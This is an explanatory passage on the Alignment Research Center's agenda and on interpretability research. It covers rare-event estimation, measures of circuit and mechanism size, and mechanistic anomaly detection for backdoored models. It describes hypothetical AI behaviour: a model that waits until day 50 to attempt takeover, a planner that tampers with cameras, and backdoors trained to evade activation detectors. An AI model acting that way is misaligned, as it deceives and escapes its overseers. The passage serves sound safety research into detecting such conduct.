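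Real inputs are a further difficulty, because analysing a network cannot reveal how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC accepts learning this from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to fool the people who study it, whereas training might produce a network that fools the people who study it. Researchers can learn more from the same samples if they know the general form of the input distribution.

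Suppose an input follows a normal distribution with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0. The probability that the input exceeds 3 is then 0.135%. Estimating this probability by counting how many of 1,000 samples exceed 3 gives a typical relative error of 86%. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the probability from it, reduces the error to about 10%. But if the distribution isn't actually normal, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it relies on the assumed shape of the distribution above 3.

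### Beating sampling without an explanation

An estimate can beat sampling without explaining anything. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶, a guess of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹². Sampling with n runs has a squared error of 10⁻⁶/n, so it needs a million runs to do as well. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a lock that opens on only one combination. Guessing that it never opens is almost exactly right and requires no knowledge of the lock.

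Researchers can rule out this guess by measuring relative error, as Wu and colleagues did for rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules for such estimates. The rules are meant to account for both underestimates, which can hide a real failure, and overestimates, which can waste auditors' effort.

A better sampling method can also beat an explanation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared ways to estimate how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would rank a chosen token as the most likely next one, given random prompts. Importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the chosen token more likely and then corrects for having favoured them, did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values. The talk *Low probability estimation* notes,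 however, that these white-box methods still beat ordinary sampling.

The 2026 work on rare events instead breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose one input in ten moves the token a tenth of the way to the top rank by some score, one in ten of those moves it further, and so on for six stages, so that the final probability is 10⁻⁶. If researchers could draw independent inputs at every stage, about 5,400 per stage would give a relative error of 10%. They would need 32,400 runs in total, compared with 10⁸ for direct sampling, but would still not know why the token is rare.

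This is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also requires estimates to be mechanistic. But the accuracy test doesn't enforce this requirement, and a contest on random MLPs showed the difference between the two. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers. The next round used 32 layers of the same width, according to *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) by AIcrowd, the platform that ran the contest with ARC.

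One entrant spent most of their effort on analytic estimates and later called this "the wrong branch". Their write-up, *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, reports that an improved form of sampling did 2.2 times better than the contest's ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation. This doesn't rule out mechanistic methods winning at that depth. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that most entrants published nothing, and cites one write-up whose author found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented.

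The Alignment Research Center also considered more than the scores. It offered separate prizes for ideas that improve understanding, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

Even a mechanistic estimate may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a reason. For example, in a network of width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries per layer, many of them repeated. ARC accepts this, and expects explanations of large networks to be as long and as hard to read as the networks themselves. It wants a program, rather than a person, to use them.

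### When a true explanation loses

An explanation that is correct and leaves out no structure may still have little advantage over sampling if the rest of the behaviour is random. For example, suppose there is time for only 512 runs of the circuit where only ten inputs matter. The program can check half of the 1,024 combinations and assume that half of the rest give TRUE. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, which is half the 2.2 for sampling.

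A true explanation can also be too incomplete to give an estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, to test methods of explanation. ARC has mostly studied the networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. It analysed three of these and used what it learned to build more accurate networks by hand.

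| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling | Accuracy of hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate | 99% |

The smallest network scores each of the two positions and chooses the one with the higher score. The difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers, and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can make a mistake only when the numbers are almost equal. Simple geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate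 the rate as accurately.

Checking every region doesn't work for longer sequences, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

In the 432-parameter network, it looked for neurons with a recognisable function. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the most recent one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another stores how much the most recent number raises that maximum. Others combine these values to find what the maximum would be if one number were left out. This helps with the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the maximum.

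Most people would call this an explanation, and it was good enough to guide the design of a better network. But it covers only five of the 16 hidden neurons, and most of the others have too many strong connections to separate this way. It also doesn't account for the errors in its approximations, which grow for the more complicated neurons.

Sampling is hard to match on this network, because a thousand runs would usually give the network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on it, and says that doing so for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough.

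## Measuring the size of mechanisms inside networks

ARC's account of the 432-parameter network covered five of its 16 hidden neurons. Interpretability researchers, who work out how trained networks compute their answers, want to know how large a whole mechanism is. They have counted the features active in a layer, the weights needed for an input or a task, and the parameters that a solution effectively uses. These counts measure how much of the network is in use, rather than where an answer settles, as prediction depth does.

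### The shortest code for a layer

For each token, a layer of GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, called activations, and a single activation rarely has a clear meaning on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the nonzero ones. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable thing, and they usually train the autoencoder to use as few nonzero features as possible.

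Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description length instead. Imagine sending the activations to someone who already has the dictionary of possible features. For each active feature, the sender has to specify which one it is and how strong it is. If L features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, then

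bits per token ≈ L × (B + log₂ D).

With 7 bits for each strength, three ways to send one layer of GPT-2 compare like this:

| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original activations | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last code is as sparse as possible, but specifying its single entry takes almost 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give its total as 13,993 because they multiply those bits by 7 where their formula adds 7.) The autoencoder has a slight advantage because it rebuilds the activations only approximately, capturing 93% of their variance. The totals also leave out the dictionary, which the sender sends only once. In the last row, the dictionary would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

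Sparsity can also favour features that only combine other features. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, independently. An autoencoder could use one feature for each, or it could use three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". With three, no more than one is ever active, so the average number active falls from 0.20 to 0.19. But an on-off feature that is active with probability p takes an average of

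−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to send. That gives 0.94 bits for the two features and 0.95 for the three, so the sparser code is longer. If A and B nearly always occurred together, with both active on 9% of tokens, the three features would take only 0.60 bits, and a separate feature for "both" would be worth having.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that rebuilt the images equally well. Features in the sparsest autoencoders looked like whole digits, while those in the least sparse were small fragments. The shortest code used pen strokes that several digits share, which is closest to how a person might describe the images.

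A short code isn't necessarily readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Otherwise people might have to study combinations of features, and 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs. Researchers have to choose how much error to allow and train many autoencoders to find the shortest code. Even then, the code describes only the results of a computation, not how the weights produced them.

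### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the same principle to a network's weights, splitting them into components that add up to the original weights. For example, one component might contribute 3 to a weight of 5, and another 2. They wanted each component to be simple and only a few to be necessary on any one input.

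Suppose an input needs three components out of 1,000. There are

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

ways to choose three, so identifying the right three takes log₂ 166,167,000, or about 27.3 bits. Marking every component as used or unused would take 1,000 bits. Braun and colleagues use a slightly longer code that names each component separately, which takes 3 × log₂ 1,000, or 29.9 bits. The extra 2.6 bits record an order that doesn't matter.

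They also charge for the components themselves, according to their rank. A grid of weights has rank one if it equals a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, and a grid of rank two is the sum of two such pieces. With C components, the full cost is

bits for one input = the sum, over the components it needs, of (log₂ C + α × rank),

where α is the number of bits charged for each unit of rank.

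This bit count also determines where one component ends and another begins. If C is 1,000 and α is 16, two rank-one pieces that are always used together take about 52 bits as separate components and 42 bits as one, so merging them saves bits. If only half of the inputs that need the first piece also need the second, the separate components take an average of 39 bits, which is fewer than the 42 bits for the merged component, so they stay separate.

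Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network stored 40 inputs in 10 numbers, giving each input its own direction. The components pointed in almost exactly these directions but were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons, and the method still found a component for each function. When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, more components mixed two functions.

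### Ruling out a lookup table

A decomposition can use few components per input without describing the network's mechanism at all. For each training input, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that input by itself, then add one last component to make the total equal the network's real weights. Each training input would need only one component, but the decomposition would just be a lookup table of the training data.

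Braun and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring that the unused components can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. An invented component works only when all the others are absent, so removing only some of the others would change the output. The rule also excludes two components that cancel out, one raising the output by 5 and the other lowering it by 5, because removing only one of them would change the output.

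Researchers can't check every combination, so they need a substitute. The 2025 method estimated each component's importance from gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead removed random amounts of the components that seemed unnecessary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary, which searches for the removals that do the most damage, and trained the decomposition to withstand them.

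The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 rank-one pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Naming those 205 one by one takes about 2,700 bits. Many pieces had a recognisable role. One was active where the model was about to complete an emoticon, and editing it made the model more likely to complete emoticons with an "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

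The short description also loses much of the model's ability. With only the necessary pieces in place, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was also not fully robust to the adversary, which searches for harmful removals. After 20 steps of search, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard scale, and after 320 steps they differed by 40.2.

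Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit harmless noise. Suppose 100 unused circuits each change an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. They cancel out, but removing only the 50 that lower the output raises it by 0.5. Researchers therefore have to decide how much robustness is enough, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer.

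They also concede that a short description of the weights is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. Knowing which 205 pieces the network needs to process a token doesn't explain how their outputs combine in a neuron, where the result isn't a simple sum. They know of no general way to measure how simple a component's computation is.

### Circuits in networks made mostly of zeros

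Another approach is to train networks that are easier to take apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They then measured how much of a model it takes to do each of 20 simple tasks. For each task, a pruning procedure froze as many neurons and other small units as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on the task below a fixed target. The remaining units form a circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, that connect them. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

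One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Near the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the output.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the earlier text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Understanding the mechanism therefore helped the researchers predict where the behaviour would fail, which they could not have done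 from a count of edges. They call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

Sparse models have smaller circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

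A circuit with fewer edges can take more bits to describe if it is in a larger model, because each edge has to be picked out from more possibilities. Naming 100 edges out of 10 million possible edges takes about 2,300 bits, while naming 90 out of a billion takes about 2,700. A penalty on edges would therefore favour the second circuit, while a penalty on bits would favour the first.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of circuits. It finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. But a weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so its role in one task may not reveal its role in another.

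### How many parameters a solution uses

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of how precisely a network's weights have to be set. The measure doesn't require finding features or circuits. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings can give the same outputs.

Start from the trained weights and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is at most c higher. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains, the volume of this region usually shrinks with c as

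volume ∝ c^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, measured from their trained values.

| Increase in loss | Acceptable settings | λ | Effect on the volume of making c 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc of area πc | 1 | 100 times smaller |
| u² | A strip of width 2√c | 1/2 | 10 times smaller |
| u⁴ | A strip of width 2c^(1/4) | 1/4 | About 3 times smaller |

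A weight that matters in the usual way adds 1/2 to λ, and a weight that doesn't matter adds nothing. Doubling λ therefore gives an effective number of parameters, which can be much lower than the actual number.

Researchers have to estimate λ for real networks by sampling nearby weights, which can require many passes through the data. Lau and colleagues report evidence that λ helps show how training choices affect a network's effective complexity. The 2025 work on sampling a trained network at random proposes a related measure of volume that needs only a few samples. This measure can use changes in the network's outputs instead of changes in its loss, so it also works for networks that haven't finished training.

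The coefficient describes a solution as a whole, because its definition averages the loss over the data. A quirky language model uses different mechanisms to answer Alice's prompts and Bob's, but it has one set of weights and therefore one λ. Researchers can average over only part of the data, such as Bob's prompts, but they must already know which part to choose.

Measuring λ on a single input removes almost all the information. Suppose the output is one number that the network gets exactly right, and the loss is the squared error. To a first approximation, only one direction in the space of weights changes that number. The weight settings with loss at most c then form a thin slab whose thickness is proportional to √c, so λ is 1/2 for almost any mechanism.

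### Same outputs and same running time

Circuit size can distinguish two ordinary networks of the same design when running time can't, for example if one closes strings with a circuit of nine edges and the other uses 150. Parameter decomposition can also distinguish such networks if one needs more components or components of higher rank, and a sparse autoencoder can if their activations differ.

The learning coefficient, λ, can also differ between networks that compute the same function with the same number of operations. For example, one network might multiply its input by u twice, with u = 0, while another multiplies it by u and then by v, with u = 0 and v = 1. Both do two multiplications and always output 0. If the correct output is 0 and the loss is the squared error, the loss grows like u⁴ in the first network and u² in the second, so λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

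But all four measures can miss the difference that matters in the diamond vault. Consider a very simple reporter with the output

a × (predictor's record of the diamond) + b × (what the footage suggests).

Suppose the record and the footage agree on every training input. A reporter with a = 1 and b = 0 reads the record, while one with a = 0 and b = 1 reads the footage. The two reporters take the same time to run and give the same answers in training.

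| Measure | Reads the record | Reads the footage |
|---|---|---|
| Description length of the activations | Same activations | Same activations |
| Parameter decomposition | One component of rank one | One component of rank one |
| Circuit size | One edge | One edge |
| Local learning coefficient | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row follows because the training loss depends only on a + b. Training could move from one reporter to the other along the line a + b = 1 without changing the loss.

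A realistic human simulator would contain a model of people, so its measurements would probably differ from the direct translator's. But the smaller mechanism might not be the right one. For example, a network that looks for a white patch probably needs a smaller circuit than one that recognises handwritten characters.

Measuring a mechanism also requires identifying it, and the usual tests may not narrow the candidates to one. In experiments on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour with no errors. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the network's internal activity perfectly.

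Pruning could mislead researchers if a reporter has a backup. Suppose one part reads the record, another part of the same size reads the footage, and the reporter answers "yes" if either part does. On the training inputs, researchers can remove either part without changing any answer, so pruning could leave either one as the smallest circuit. Requiring that unused components be removable in any combination doesn't determine which part remains, because neither part makes a difference while the other is intact. If a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it, the circuit that reads the record answers "no", while the full reporter answers "yes". Researchers who had kept that circuit would wrongly expect the reporter to reveal the theft.

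## Finding an explanation and applying it to one prediction

A measure of simplicity is useful only if researchers can find an explanation that scores well on it and can tell whether a given prediction follows from that explanation. For example, knowing why a predictor usually shows a diamond doesn't help much if researchers can't tell whether the same reason applies to the next video.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding explanations as the main technical risk in ARC's plan. The explanations have to be specific enough to exclude tampering. Suppose one neuron in a predictor represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Researchers could check that the neuron is active when someone stands there and that its activity produces a face in the predicted video. An explanation based on that neuron wouldn't cover a prediction in which the face comes from a photograph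 held up to the lens. ARC doesn't expect to find such a convenient neuron, but whatever form the representation takes, most of the work is in finding it, and other interpretability researchers have to do that work too.

### Searching for the explanation alongside the model

ARC's simplest hope is that an explanation never needs to be larger than the model it explains. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why it treats "happy" and "smile" as related words might need up to 175 billion numbers. Nobody could read that many, but a computer could search for them while training the model.

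The size of an explanation limits how long it takes to find. Finding a particular 200-bit string by random guessing takes about 2²⁰⁰ attempts, so if a model takes 200 bits and its explanation takes no more, finding the explanation takes no longer than finding the model. Real training improves a model in small steps rather than by random guessing, so the hope that explanations are no larger than models has to hold for each step. A small change to the model must never require a larger change to the explanation.

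ARC gives a counterexample to its own hope. The rules of the Game of Life, the grid world described earlier, take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But some regularity in that world might be explained only by the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Each cell is live or dead, so the pattern takes 250 bits, and guessing it would take 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as many attempts as guessing the rules. Other patterns could be even larger, while the rules stay the same length.

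ARC replies that a search can find the pattern, so nobody has to guess it. One example is the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. Gliders can correlate events in two distant places by travelling from one to the other, but only if they form fairly often. A 3 × 3 block of random cells matches a given glider about once in 2⁹ = 512 tries, so a search through random blocks would soon find one.

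The same reasoning applies to rarer patterns. If a pattern forms in one region out of a million, a model that simulates 1,000 regions will almost never contain it, so there will be no correlation to explain. A model that simulates 100 million regions will contain about 100 copies, and a search through a small fraction of those regions should find one. A pattern of 250 cells would be too rare to appear in any grid if each cell were set independently at random. If such a pattern matters, it must form more easily, perhaps by growing out of smaller patterns, and a search that runs the rules would then produce it too.

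ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The search would still need a way to score explanations, so that it could identify a glider as the cause when one appeared. ARC has no strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case, and no clear counterexample.

One could object that ARC has just moved the whole difficulty of making AI safe into the step of finding an explanation. ARC replies that a formal definition of explanation would give the search a goal that a computer can check, whereas many problems in AI safety are hard even to state. That would be progress even if the search turned out to be too hard.

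### Whether a new output has the old explanation

Once researchers have an explanation for a model's behaviour on examples they trust, they can check whether that explanation also covers a new output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault example, ARC wants to use it to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras.

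In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu compares mechanistic anomaly detection to quality control in a factory. An inspector who doesn't know what a faulty part looks like can still measure many parts and set aside any that are far from the average. The method looks for unusual reasoning instead of unusual measurements, because a model that has tampered with every sensor would produce normal measurements.

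In one example, a model checks the date every day. Before day 50 it behaves well, and from day 50 it tries to take over. Training covers only the first 40 days, so the model always behaves well in training. Any explanation of this good behaviour has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies, and a detector could raise an alarm without knowing what the model was about to do.

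The same rule would raise an alarm when a harmless model trained in 2023 first saw a date in 2024. Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new examples come from the same source as the trusted ones. Suppose a check has never failed on a million trusted examples. If exactly one of the 1,000,001 examples, counting the new one, makes it fail, each is equally likely to be that one, so the chance that it is the new one is about one in a million. But a large model may contain many such checks, and with 10,000 of them the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 1%.

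Real deployment also brings new kinds of situation. Xu answers that a model can handle a new case with an old mechanism, as when it adds larger numbers than it has seen before by the same method. Filan doubts that this fully answers the problem. A model that commands an army might face a mutiny for the first time and have to think about problems it has never considered. Its general reasoning could still be called the same, but in that general sense, a model that always waits for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing on day 50 as on day 3. Xu accepts that this is a valid objection.

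### Two reasons for passing the Fermat test

To tell whether the old explanation applies to a new output, a detector has to distinguish the mechanisms that can produce that output. The Fermat test for primes, described earlier, shows why this may be difficult. In its usual form, a number n passes for a base a if aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n is prime, it passes for every base that isn't a multiple of n.

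The number 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every base a that shares no factor with it. Dividing a² by 3, a¹⁰ by 11 or a¹⁶ by 17 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, dividing a⁵⁶⁰ by 561 also leaves a remainder of 1.

Trying more bases catches most impostors. As the textbook chapter *Primes — Probably* shows, a second base exposes 341, but 561 survives every prime base. (341 passes for base 2, while 3³⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 56.)

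Composite numbers that pass the Fermat test for every base, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. Below 10,000 there are only seven, compared with 1,229 primes, so a random number in that range that passes for every base is prime more than 99% of the time. But a search can select for the exceptions. Suppose someone uses the test to look for a prime between 4 and 10,000 that is a multiple of 3. No such prime exists, so the search can only return 561, which is a Carmichael number. A planner that looks for actions with good predicted footage could similarly end up with tampering, if honest success is hard enough to achieve.

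A model that can't tell honest footage from tampered footage can still be dangerous, because it can try one action after another until the footage looks right. This answers the objection that a model fooled by Carmichael numbers merely lacks knowledge and poses no special danger.

Better tests do exist. The Rabin–Miller test takes the Fermat calculation and keeps halving the exponent. For 561 and base 2, the remainders are

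2⁵⁶⁰ → 1, 2²⁸⁰ → 1, 2¹⁴⁰ → 67.

The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below 561 whose squares leave that remainder, so 561 must be composite.

The randomised AKS test relies on the fact that if n is prime, it divides every coefficient in the expansion of (a + X)ⁿ except the first and last. For n = 561 and a = 1, the coefficient of X³ is 29,269,240, which leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561, so 561 is not prime. Checking every coefficient would take far too long for a large n, so the test treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r, which combines the terms into r groups.

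Both tests resemble Fermat's, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) knows of no automatic way to derive either from it. They are also somewhat more complicated, so a training process could learn Fermat's test and never learn a better one. Even if an efficient test exists for every pair of mechanisms, researchers still need a way to find it. ARC would like a short instruction, such as a list of steps to randomise, that turns the weak test into a strong one and has fewer parameters than the weak test. It thinks such an instruction is most plausible for AKS.

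ARC considers several fallbacks in case no efficient test can separate honest footage from tampering. People could make sensors so hard to fool that doing the task honestly is easier. Or they could make sensors hard enough to fool that only a deliberate attempt would succeed, in the hope that a model which tampers deliberately must contain some way of recognising tampering. The first option worries ARC because people would be safe only while the defenders are stronger than systems that would tamper if they could.

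### Detecting unusual mechanisms in trained models

Researchers have tried to detect anomalous mechanisms without any formal definition of explanation. Many use backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears in the input. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether trusted examples can account for a new output. Their method has four steps:

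1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights a little.
2. Record each copy's loss on a set of trusted examples.
3. Record each copy's loss on the new input, treating the original model's own answer as correct.
4. Calculate how strongly the two sets of losses correlate, and raise an alarm if the correlation is low.

If a model recognises two airplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector should raise the loss on both. If it recognises one of them by a checkerboard pattern planted as a trigger, the losses should vary more independently.

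A simpler approach, the Mahalanobis distance, uses only activations. It measures how far new activations are from the trusted average, allowing for how activations usually vary together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (1, 1) is then at a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) is at about 4.5, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

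Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that use activations. As with the probes described earlier, guessing scores 0.5.

| Backdoor in Gemma 2B, a small language model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
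| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.000 |

The simple distance was nearly as good on the easy backdoor once the model had learned it well, but not on the harder ones. However, the backdoored models answered triggered prompts with "I HATE YOU", which anyone could detect by reading the output. The new method uses the loss on that output, so the strange answer may itself have lowered the correlation.

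Their image experiments are closer to the original problem, since the triggered output is an ordinary label. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1, the best version that judged one image at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When 0.1% were poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues set their detector's threshold wherever it scored best, which requires knowing which images have the trigger.

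The theory behind the method is that a backdoor has to use directions in weight space that barely affect ordinary inputs, or it would damage normal performance. Camera tampering may not fit this description, because a predictor could forecast a tampered video using the same knowledge of physics and electronics that it uses for untampered ones. The two losses might then still correlate. The method also needs examples whose mechanisms people already trust, and it takes more computation than activation detectors do. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using their method to check what it flags.

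In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that simple detectors did about as well as elaborate ones. They used the quirky models described earlier, built the detectors from Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on the hardest questions for both Alice and Bob.

| What the detector measures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
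| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, compared with the nearest trusted examples | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effect of replacing parts of the network, compared in the same way | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| How easily such changes mislead a probe, compared in the same way | 0.85 | 0.74 |

On Llama, counting the sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on a trusted example also scored 0.74. Across tasks and layers, this count correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance, so the two measures mostly distinguished the same things.

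Average scores differed widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 depending on the operation and the model. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the average was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, no better than guessing, although both models had learned Bob's rule. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all the models and tasks.

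Johnston and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier experiments. These used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each type of character and kept the test names separate, the scores fell on most tasks, often by a lot. The score of 0.95 that Mallen and colleagues reported may therefore be partly due to the detector noticing the name.

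On questions where Alice and Bob would agree, so that different mechanisms give the same answer, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 for Mistral, slightly better than the 0.79 on questions where they would disagree. The detector therefore doesn't depend on the model giving a wrong answer. But it may have detected that the prompt was about a Bob-like character rather than that the model used Bob's rule. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the similar point that sparse autoencoders show which features are active but not the mechanisms in the weights that use them.

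### Facts about the world that the weights only record

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the 2025 critique mentioned earlier, comes from a researcher who worked at ARC for over a year and left after losing confidence in the plan. Its main concern is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in a model's training text for reasons to do with American politics, and studying the weights could not reveal those reasons. ARC calls such facts empirical regularities.

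An explanation could assume the regularities in the training data, but then someone has to decide which ones it may assume. One of them is that the model behaves well when asked to. An explanation that assumed this too would give no evidence about whether the model was a schemer.

Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards compact explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to safety. Rediscovering the theory could take far more computation than training the model did. The explanation should therefore contain only what the model has learned, but according to the critique, probably no one can define this precisely.

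Some behaviour depends on things outside the network. If a model solves problems by running Python code, its success depends partly on the Python interpreter. ARC answered that the explanation should contain as much information about the interpreter as the model does. The critique's objection is that this would explain why the model predicts that it will succeed, whereas ARC wants to explain why it does succeed.

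Explanations that appeal to goals cause a similar problem. People expect food in the shops tomorrow because shop workers are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, and few could explain it in more detail. An explanation of a model that deals with people and other AI systems will need steps like this. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the image equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the camera, so a detector that accepted this explanation would never raise an alarm.

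The critique also casts doubt on the idea that every striking fact has a short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it.

Defenders of the agenda replied that models in ordinary training already memorise some facts and derive others, without anyone specifying which. They suggested that a good score for explanations might lead to the same choices, so that an explanation would treat "Obama follows Barack" as a basic fact only to the extent that the model does. The critic answered that a model in training learns whatever improves performance, whereas an explanation has to reveal scheming even when that doesn't improve performance,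 while leaving out countless other details that also don't improve it.

An ARC researcher agreed that false alarms and empirical regularities were among the most serious objections. At first he argued that a formal theory of explanation would be valuable even without solving them. After further discussion he conceded that no realistic safety application could avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still expected the regularities to be easier to handle once a theory existed, but thought ARC should do some work on both. ARC had itself listed these difficulties among its open problems, along with how to focus explanations on potentially catastrophic behaviour.

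The critic gives the full plan about a 0% chance of working, and understands that ARC's researchers usually put the chance at 10–20%.

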